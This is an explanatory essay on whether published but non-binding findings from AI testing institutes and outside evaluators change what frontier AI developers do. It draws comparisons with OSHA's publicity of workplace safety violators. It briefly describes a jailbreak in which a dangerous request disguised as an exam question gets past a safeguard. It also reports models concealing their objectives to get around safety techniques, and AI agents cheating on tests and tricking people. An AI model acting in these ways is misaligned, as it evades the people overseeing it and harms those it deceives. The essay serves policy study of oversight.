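# Do published but non-binding regulator findings change what AI developers do?

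## What can a regulator do if it can only publish and recommend?

Some public bodies oversee an industry but have no power to give it orders. They run tests, investigate accidents, publish what they learn and recommend changes. Air-accident investigators in several countries work this way, as do the government institutes in Britain and the United States that test the most capable AI models, often before their public release. Their findings are non-binding, meaning that a company has no legal duty to act on them and faces no penalty for refusing. To find out whether such findings change what AI developers do, we first need to be clear about what these bodies can do and what would count as a change.

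### Tests and findings

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model at the cutting edge of capability, and says these models may pose new safety and security risks because of what they can do.

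A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves unsafely or has safeguards that fail. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four techniques from the UK testing body's first year. Automated tests put large sets of questions to a model, and a second model grades the answers against a key written by experts. Agent tests give the model software tools and a task, such as finding a hidden marker inside a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and try to get past its safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people with only ordinary tools such as internet search. The automated tests take a few days and the deepest work takes several weeks, so the institute planned to run the slower tests when the quick ones gave a worrying result.

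In an invented example, a tester asks a model 100 times how to make a toxic gas, and the model refuses every time. The tester then words the same request as a chemistry exam question, and the model answers in 40 of 100 attempts. The finding is that the safeguard fails when the request is disguised this way. The fairly obvious fix is to train the model or its filter to recognise the disguise, then run the 100 attempts again.

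A finding is a conclusion about a product or company that an outside body has reached and written down, and one report can hold several. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues counted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports. They classed 211 of these, fewer than one in five, as adverse. An adverse finding had to be based on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and show a credible hazard by the standards of the labs' own frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, labs state which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of danger.

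### The ladder of powers

Public bodies differ in how much pressure they can put on a company to fix a problem. This table lists their powers roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Test with permission | Examine a model that the company agrees to share | Nothing; it can withhold access (non-binding) |
| Publish | Put the results in front of the public | Nothing (non-binding) |
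| Name the company | Attach a result to a particular company or model | Nothing (non-binding) |
| Recommend a fix | State the change it wants | Nothing (non-binding) |
| Require a public reply | Make the company say whether it will act, and why | Answer, though it may still refuse the fix |
| Fine | Charge the company for a breach | Pay, and usually correct the fault |
| Block | Stop or delay a release or sale | Keep the product off the market |

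People often confuse three of the softer tools. Naming and shaming means publishing the identity of a poor performer so that customers, investors, neighbours and reporters will put pressure on it. A workplace safety agency might, for example, issue a press release about the unguarded machines it found at a particular factory. An advisory recommendation goes to the party that can fix the problem. An accident board might ask an aircraft manufacturer to redesign a valve, and the manufacturer may decline. Comply-or-explain does impose a duty, but only to follow a code or state publicly why not. If a stock exchange's code calls for a separate chair and chief executive, a company that gives both jobs to one person must explain why in its annual report.

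A recommendation may also have a backstop, a binding power that can follow if the company ignores the advice. The same body may hold that power, or a different one may. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts the treatment of AI with car safety in the United States, where one agency both publishes findings and sets binding rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national safety standards.

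In June 2026 Britain and the United States responded differently to the same two AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Britain's institute had tested both before their launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange of 16 June in which one peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that the government had advised companies and regulators on protecting themselves, and that existing regulators would handle AI risks in their own sectors. The US government had used export controls to cut off access to the models, and another peer said it gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply.

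### The UK and US institutes

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (also AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI tests whether models can help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they can act on their own in ways that escape human oversight, how strong their safeguards are, and how they affect society, for example by manipulating people's beliefs. It tested 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament from Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI. A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan told Parliament that AISI had more than 100 technical staff and that the government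 could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own technology.

Despite that expertise, AISI depends on the companies for access. It sees unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements, as Paul Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. A month later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 after leaving AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, gives no confirmed reason for the decision. Only the week before the launch, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release.

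On AISI's first anniversary, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and added, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." This is partly because AISI considered the science too young to support confident assurances that a system is safe. The tests have no pass mark, so a lab cannot present a clean result as a licence, and AISI cannot fail a model. Ilott and Leung also wrote that the institute cannot release all its results because many contain sensitive material.

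The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

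NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's remit is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also industry's main point of contact in government and must guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which are unusual duties for a watchdog. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements first, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by the time of the later agreements, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that labs also hand over versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. In August 2026 the administration finalised further voluntary tests, which measure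 hacking ability. A White House official would not immediately tell Reuters how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

A developer's permission matters most for models that the public cannot yet use. CAISI has also assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, without needing any company's agreement, because their weights are open and anyone can download and run them.

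Neither institute is strictly a regulator. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, although ministers have begun to seek stronger powers. In October 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported on a proposed clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems.

### Testers outside government

Much of the published testing comes from organisations with no public authority. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates frontier models and how labs manage their risks. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, recommends changes to each company by name. For example, it recommends that OpenAI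 remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

These groups have roughly the same powers as AISI and CAISI. They can test models where a lab allows it, publish findings, name labs and recommend changes, so their experience is useful evidence about regulators. If a lab fixes a fault because a nonprofit wrote about it, publication was probably enough without official power behind it. It is harder to conclude that a lab would ignore a regulator because it ignored a campaign group, since it might still listen to an institute whose government can pass laws.

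Evaluations of frontier models are often not independent of the labs that build them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that labs publish alongside new models, and found that the labs had carried out 68% of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators took money from the developers they were helping to evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* concludes that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) does accept outside testing in principle, as additional evidence about what models can do and how well safeguards work.

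### What counts as change

A company's response to a finding is anything it says or does about it, including a refusal. Change is narrower and has four steps that are easily confused. In the first, acknowledgement, the lab whose filter the chemistry exam prompt got past says publicly that it has seen the result and accepts it. In the second, it makes a promise, which might be to retrain the filter by the spring. The third is remediation, when the new filter is running in the product. The fourth is lower risk, which requires that people who want the gas now find it harder to get the instructions. A lab can complete the first three steps without achieving the fourth, because the new filter may catch exam questions but miss the same request written as a short story.

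A second test is needed to tell whether a company's fix has lowered the risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)*, a proposal for private bodies that would check AI companies, would have the company document what it changed and why. The checking body would then retest the product in the setting where people use it and check whether the fix had broken anything related. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* similarly argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards, since either set alone can mislead. For example, a good score with a filter on doesn't show what the model could do if someone got past the filter. Even a clean retest may not stay valid, because small later changes to a model can override its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024)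 raised this problem after interviews with 16 experts.

Official claims about the institutes' influence are mostly about fixing vulnerabilities. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release. The claim is substantial if true, but Narayan gave no count and did not say how much harder the repaired models became to misuse.

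### The attribution problem

Suppose the lab adds the new filter three weeks after the tester publishes its report. The report may have prompted the change, even if the lab doesn't say so, since an announcement could draw attention to the fault or show attackers where to look. Or the lab may have found the weakness months earlier and already scheduled the filter, in which case the report changed at most the date. These cases can look the same from outside.

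Casper and colleagues dealt with this in the Belfer Center study by counting a company as having responded only if it had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, "with explicit attribution" to the finding. Anyone can check a count made this way, but it misses repairs that companies don't publicly attribute to a finding, and there may be many of those. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards so that it could find weaknesses and help to fix them. Repairs that begin in such private exchanges may never be publicly linked to the findings that led to them.

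The rule can also overstate a tester's influence. A lab that had already planned a repair may still thank a government tester for it, because doing so makes the lab look cooperative. Dates help a little in spotting such cases, especially where the lab announced its plans before the finding came out. Comparing companies helps more. If companies that a tester named fix a fault sooner than similar, unnamed companies with the same fault, publicity is a much more likely cause. That comparison is hard to make because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and the same few bodies test most of them.

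## Why would a company act on a finding it is free to ignore?

A published finding influences a company through other people. A tester publishes the finding, and someone who can hurt or help the company notices it. The company expects that person to respond, so it changes its product to avoid the harm or win the benefit. Any of these steps can fail, so a finding can be correct, public and serious and still change nothing.

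### From publication to change

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, called this chain an "action cycle". They studied American laws that make companies and public bodies publish facts about themselves, such as food labels and reports of toxic pollution. In their cycle, a law requires disclosure, the organisation publishes the information, users take it in and act on it, and the organisation notices their actions and responds.

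Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County is an example of how published findings can change customers' choices and, in turn, what businesses do. Since 1997, the county has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners can see it before deciding to eat there. Early research suggested that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Kitchens also became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

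American states had much less success when they tried to make hospitals disclose medical errors. Distinguishing an error from an unavoidable bad outcome can take an expert investigation, and few people are present when an error happens. Some of the key records were kept in county courthouses. Where hospital report cards existed, most patients ignored them and asked their doctor or family instead, and many had little choice of hospital.

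Fung and colleagues concluded that people use information only when it helps them get something they want, fits the way they already make decisions and makes sense to them. Much the same applies to the companies the information is about. A carmaker may see sales of a rollover-prone model fall and still need three or four years to respond, because designing a car takes that long. AI labs can retrain a filter much faster, but because their systems change so quickly, a slow report may describe a model that few people still use. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

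A disclosure can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. If shoppers use nutrition labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy but done little to reduce heart disease. The result would be similar if a lab trained its model only to pass the published test. Such failures seem to be common. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) looked at eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and abroad in *Full Disclosure* and found that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

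Companies sometimes act before anyone has reacted to a disclosure. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases were published, and food companies launched healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. A lab that expects a tester to publish a fault might likewise fix it first. Counting only changes made after publication would miss that fix.

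A regulator's finding differs from these disclosures because the regulator writes it and can use it to condemn the company. In *Regulatory Shaming*, Yadin (2019) uses that term for agencies publishing negative information about companies to change their conduct. A label that lists the grams of trans fat in a snack lets shoppers judge for themselves, but a food regulator that ranked manufacturers by trans fat and denounced the worst would be shaming them. Shaming is also meant for a wider audience than shoppers, which can include investors, employees, business partners and campaigners.

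For shaming to work, the agency has to reach people who matter to the company, and they have to agree that the company did wrong and do something that damages its reputation. Yadin gives the example of an agency that directs its message about a factory at the employees when it should have gone to environmental groups. The shaming fails if the employees see nothing wrong with what their employer did. In *Shaming and Compliance*, van Erp reviewed the evidence and concluded that the effects of shaming are difficult to predict and control.

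Reports from the government AI institutes look more like disclosure than shaming. Because the UK institute's tests have no pass mark, a reader who learns that a safeguard failed in 40 of 100 attempts has to judge for themselves whether the lab behaved badly.

### A decision rule

A company can compare what it risks by ignoring a finding with what it would pay to act on it. As a simple rule, it acts when

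**pR + sF > C + D**

The figures in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that people with leverage over the company notice the finding and react | 0.2 |
| R | Cost to the company of their reaction | $100m |
| s | Chance of later binding action, such as a fine, a new law or a block on sales | 0.05 or 0.3 |
| F | Cost to the company of that action | $200m |
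| C | Cost of the fix itself | $10m |
| D | Cost of the delay, in ground lost to rivals | $40m |

Acting on the finding costs the company $50 million in total. If it estimates s, the chance of binding action, at 0.05, it expects that ignoring the finding will cost it $20 million from people's reactions and $10 million from government action. That total of $30 million is less than the cost of acting, so it ignores the finding. If ministers then start drafting a law and the company raises its estimate of s to 0.3, the expected cost of government action rises to $60 million and the total to $80 million. The company now makes the fix, even though the fault and the size of the audience haven't changed.

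With these numbers, the company changes its mind when s exceeds 0.15. If there were no prospect of binding action, publicity alone would be enough only if p rose above 0.5, two and a half times its starting value.

The rule is crude, and all six quantities are the company's own guesses. R and F should include only the losses that a fix would avoid, because a company gains nothing by repairing a fault if its customers will leave anyway. p and s tend to move together, since a news story that reaches customers usually reaches lawmakers too. The rule also leaves out conscience, although engineers often fix a dangerous fault because they don't want to ship it.

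Companies can also reduce the pressure without fixing anything. A lab might dispute the tester's method or give the tester less access next time. Some companies have less reputation to lose, and in *Should Regulators Shame Companies into Compliance?*, Yadin advises agencies to consider how sensitive a firm is to bad publicity before trying to shame it.

### Employees, investors, buyers and insurers

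Frontier labs compete for a limited pool of researchers, who can leave, complain internally or talk to reporters if their employer ignores a finding. Employee pressure has some precedent, since workers seem to have driven much of the effect of press releases about workplace safety violations.

The clearest recent sign of what AI staff think is a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. At launch, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 867 named signatories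 and 267 anonymous ones, so nearly a quarter withheld their names even though some of their own bosses had signed.

The letter shows that many lab employees worry about the pace of the technology and will organise across companies. It is weaker evidence that they would confront an employer over a published finding. The signatories addressed their request to Washington, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they asked for preparation, not for a change of pace now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording. Signing a letter that management helped to write is fairly safe, but demanding that a lab delay a profitable launch because of a test result would be riskier.

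Investors got a new source of information in October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the form a company files in the United States before it first sells stock to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic tells investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. METR's reviews of Anthropic give investors an outside account to compare with the company's own.

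A safety finding may matter to investors if the problem it describes could cost them money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes suggests that AI failures could reach investors as legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers. Nearly all of these depend on someone else reacting first, so investors mostly add to pressure from courts, governments and buyers. They have less reason to care about harm to outsiders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote so much about dangers to its shareholders and little about dangers to everyone else.

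Shareholders who did object would find it hard to outvote Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the co-founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. This control could favour safety, because the company is a public benefit corporation and must weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders and trustees could therefore accept a costly fix that shareholders would reject, or refuse one that shareholders wanted.

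Even if a company ignores a finding, investors can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones, and Anthropic will probably need their money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company is profitable and so not desperate for money, but a finding that frightened investors could make those commitments harder to pay for.

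Business customers probably have more direct influence. PitchBook (2026) estimated that they supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year. A bank or hospital group spending that much can have its security staff read a technical report and can raise the findings when its contract comes up for renewal. This resembles the arrangement that worked for the Los Angeles diners, who got the information as they were choosing.

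Anthropic sees official disapproval as a risk to its sales. It warns in its S-1 that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections, as Nolan reported. But that dispute involves a formal designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, which is a much more direct signal than a test result, and buyers who would react to the designation may never read an evaluation report.

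The same dispute shows that a powerful customer may push a lab in the wrong direction. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. This was a response to the company's refusal to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes using government buying power to improve safety, by writing independent audits into public purchasing rules, with particularly strong requirements for uses such as health and defence.

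An insurer can raise a lab's premium, exclude a particular risk from the policy or require a fix before offering cover. This could work for modest losses, such as a coding agent deleting a client's files, but Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers exclude such events from their policies, a finding about them can't affect the premium. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments rule quickly on insurers' pending requests for exclusions and require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit AI cover.

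### Courts and legislators

Manufacturers have a common-law duty to warn users about foreseeable harm, and a published finding makes it much harder for a company to argue that it didn't foresee the harm. Suppose the tester in the earlier example gets instructions for a toxic gas by posing as a chemistry examiner, the lab doesn't change its filter, and someone then uses the same trick and makes the gas. A victim's lawyer could produce the report, show when the lab received it and ask why the lab did nothing.

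The victim would still have to prove that the model's answer made a difference, which is difficult if the same instructions are in a library. But the possibility of a lawsuit gives the lab a reason to act, and a dated record showing that it fixed the problem quickly would help its defence. The same risk also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to discourage written findings or to keep testers out altogether.

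Legislators pay attention to published reports of AI misbehaviour. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI cited recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this behaviour "a warning shot to us all". A lab that reads such a statement has reason to raise its estimate of s, even if the body that published the original finding has no powers.

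The US government had already shown that binding action can come quickly. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI postpone general access to GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because they thought it had capabilities like those that had prompted the action against Anthropic. Fortune (2026), which reported both cases, described the administration as restricting and releasing models with few rules or transparency.

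These cases suggest that s is well above zero for American labs and that F can include weeks of lost sales. They don't necessarily give more influence to a body that only publishes findings, because a high chance of government action gives a company a reason to fix a fault only if the fix makes that action less likely. The officials acted on what the models could do, and without clear rules, a lab can't tell whether fixing a published fault would have prevented that action.

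Evidence from another industry suggests that legal pressure makes companies more likely to keep voluntary promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had publicly committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. This fits the decision rule well, because close inspection raises the chance that a regulator will catch and punish a fault, and inspecting competitors too means that a company puts itself at less of a disadvantage by fixing its own faults.

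Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep their promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is hard to explain by costs alone, since a threat should never make a company that weighs only costs less likely to act. Their explanation is that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A facility facing a penalty may also sign up mainly to look cooperative, then lose interest when the danger passes.

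Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their voluntary promises, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary deterrence. For AI, their results suggest that testing every lab closely would work better than threatening one lab into a promise. They also suggest the labs that most need to change may be the least likely to respond to voluntary measures. The comparison is limited because every facility in the study already had binding legal duties behind its voluntary promises, and most findings about AI models have no such backing.

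### Why the pressure may be too weak

Competition between labs is probably the biggest obstacle. Axios reported that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no lab can realistically slow down alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors.

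In the invented example, suppose tighter competition doubles the cost of delay from $40 million to $80 million. The fix and the delay would then together cost $90 million, and the company would ignore the finding even when the chance of binding action is 0.3.

But D depends heavily on what a lab would have to do to act on the finding. A lab can often patch a filter on a model already on sale without slowing other work, but if it delays a launch by three months, it might lose its lead. We should therefore expect labs to fix narrow faults fairly readily and to resist delaying launches. Testers could reduce this problem by examining rival models together and publishing the results on the same day, so that several labs have to make the same repair at once.

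A second difficulty is that most users can't judge a technical finding. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters can't tell whether 40 failures in 100 attempts is unusually bad or whether a rival's model would do worse. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, even investors, insurers and policymakers can rarely tell from public information how an evaluation was run or whether someone softened or withheld the bad results. Many of the details they would need are legitimately confidential.

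Simple public scores might give companies a reason to act. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, proposes official registers where anyone could compare AI systems on standard measures, using hiring software as an example. Scoring a hiring tool for discrimination is easier than scoring a general-purpose model for its usefulness to a terrorist. Fung and colleagues caution that ratings give up accuracy for simplicity and work best where people trust the raters and broadly agree on what counts as good.

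Even users who understand a warning may be unable to act on it. Labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other job options and little power to change their working conditions. Office workers whose employer has chosen their AI system are in a similar position.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure routinely fails and that better drafting won't fix it. People facing a complex and unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment, tend not to read the information. If they do, they often lack the background to understand it, and each new notice leaves less attention for the others. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it seems inexpensive and provokes little opposition. If the same is true of AI, a government might publish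 test results, think it had dealt with the problem and put off stronger measures.

Their argument is about information for ordinary consumers, and it is persuasive there. I don't expect published evaluations to change how the general public picks a chatbot. But a finding about a frontier model doesn't need many readers to influence its developer. One purchasing manager at a large bank or one state senator with a bill to write may be enough, and both have staff to explain the report to them.

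Frequent warnings may have less effect even on these readers. Morningstar's interviewer remarked that hardly a week seems to go by without news of an AI model going rogue. The tenth such story is less likely than the first to make a customer reconsider a contract, especially if the customer came to no harm after the other nine. Legislators may respond differently, since a series of incidents makes a better case for a law than a single one, and the state sponsors cited several together. Repeated findings could therefore lower p and raise s.

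## Does naming violators in public make companies safer?

The strongest evidence that public naming changes how companies behave comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules, but it and its state counterparts inspect less than one percent of workplaces in a year. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases in most of the country about the worst violators it found. David Michaels, who led the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

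Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that after OSHA publicised one facility's violations, other facilities followed the rules much more closely and their workers had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

### How a $40,000 cutoff made an experiment possible

According to a draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), OSHA's ten regional offices made their own choices about publicity before 2009, and some issued almost no press releases. In May 2009 headquarters told them to issue one whenever an inspection's penalties reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. The press release listed faults such as missing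 guardrails, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

Comparing the facilities that OSHA named with those it didn't would be misleading, because OSHA named the worst offenders. In slides for a later talk, Johnson (2022) said that in the ideal experiment, OSHA would choose at random which violators to publicise. The cutoff comes close to that random choice.

If one inspector fines a metalworking plant $39,500 and another fines a plant in a different town $40,500, the difference could be due to one stricter inspector or one extra loose cable, so it is almost no evidence of which plant is more dangerous. But the second plant is much more likely to appear in its local newspaper. If other factories near the second plant then become safer than those near the first, publicity is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. They plot the later outcome against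 the size of the fine and look for a sudden jump at the cutoff where publicity becomes much more likely.

The method would fail if companies or inspectors could choose which side of the cutoff a fine fell on. OSHA hadn't told the public about the cutoff, so a manager had no special reason to bargain a fine down to $39,999. Johnson found no pile-up of fines just below it, and the facilities on either side had similar records of inspections and violations. In the draft, Johnson also tested several meaningless cutoffs and found no jump there. Two regions had already used the $40,000 rule for years before 2009, and in those years Johnson found a jump at $40,000 in these two regions but not in the others.

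Johnson mainly looked at other workplaces within five kilometres of the fined facility and in the same broad sector, such as manufacturing or construction. Their managers and workers probably read the same newspapers and trade magazines. Over the next three years, inspectors found an average of 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at these workplaces if the original fine was just above the cutoff rather than just below it.

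That figure understates the effect of a press release, because the regional offices often ignored the rule. Johnson reports in the online appendix that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of the press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. Neighbours of facilities just below the cutoff averaged 2.3 violations, so that is a 73 percent drop.

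The estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.64, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the neighbours had fewer than 2.9 to begin with. We can be fairly confident that compliance improved, but much less confident that it improved by close to 73 percent.

The violations that inspectors considered most likely to cause serious harm also fell, so employers weren't just tidying up their paperwork. The improvement lasted through all three years. It was smaller among facilities further away, at about 30 percent for those within 50 kilometres, and the draft finds no effect on workplaces in other sectors.

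Johnson measured injuries by counting the inspections that OSHA opened after a death or after an accident that hospitalized at least three workers. In the draft, areas around facilities with fines just above the cutoff had 47 percent fewer of these inspections than areas around facilities with fines just below it. The number of routine, pre-planned inspections hardly differed, so the gap wasn't just a result of OSHA visiting those areas less often.

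### Where the 210 inspections come from

Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) gives the figures behind the most quoted result. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA inspected facilities in the same industry within 31 miles about 311 times, and publicity reduced violations by about 30 percent. Earlier research found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same facility by 48 percent. Multiplying 311 by 0.30 and dividing by 0.48 gives 194, which is close to the quoted 210, and rounding probably explains the difference.

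The result depends heavily on the size of the area. Johnson's draft put the equivalent at "at least 40" inspections, because it counted only the 20 or so that took place within five kilometres. The comparison also includes improvements at other facilities when measuring the effect of a press release, but only improvements at the inspected facility when measuring the effect of an inspection. If news of an ordinary inspection also makes neighbouring facilities more careful, 210 is too high. On the other hand, Johnson used the top of the 28 to 48 percent range from earlier research, and a lower figure would have made the press release look even more effective.

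Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. The cutoff design deals with much of this objection, since those other influences should be about the same on both sides of $40,000. Foulke also pointed out that a company with a hundred minor violations might never be fined enough to get a press release. Johnson's results don't address this, and a regulator that names companies only for the worst single failures may overlook those with many smaller ones.

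In *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter that releases later fell from a few dozen a month to four or five, and that the Trump administration had sharply cut the practice.

### Why unnamed employers reacted

Johnson's explanation is that employers feared how their own workers would respond. Workers who read about hazards at a similar plant might demand repairs, ask for higher pay or leave, and they can press such demands harder where unions are strong. In counties where OSHA's inspectors had met unions relatively often, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at facilities within ten kilometres, but it made no difference in the other counties. Johnson found a similar split between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay union dues.

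This evidence is suggestive, but strongly unionised counties differ from others in many ways, and there was no cutoff that made union strength effectively random. The injury figures point in the same direction but are too uncertain to be conclusive.

Managers may also have used the press releases to learn what OSHA was looking for. Johnson tested this by separating the kinds of violation described in a release from all other kinds. Both fell by 0.22 per inspection, which Johnson took as evidence against this explanation. But the publicised kinds were less common to start with, so they fell by about 25 percent and the others by about 15 percent. Some managers probably did learn from the releases, although that can't explain why the other violations fell.

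The effect was also larger in places served by a small local newspaper, which was more likely to print the story. Some customers also reacted to the publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

Workers can also respond by reporting their own employer. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, examined 554 OSHA press releases and more than a million tips. After a release, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15 percent. The increase came mainly when news outlets covered the release, when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and where unions were strong.

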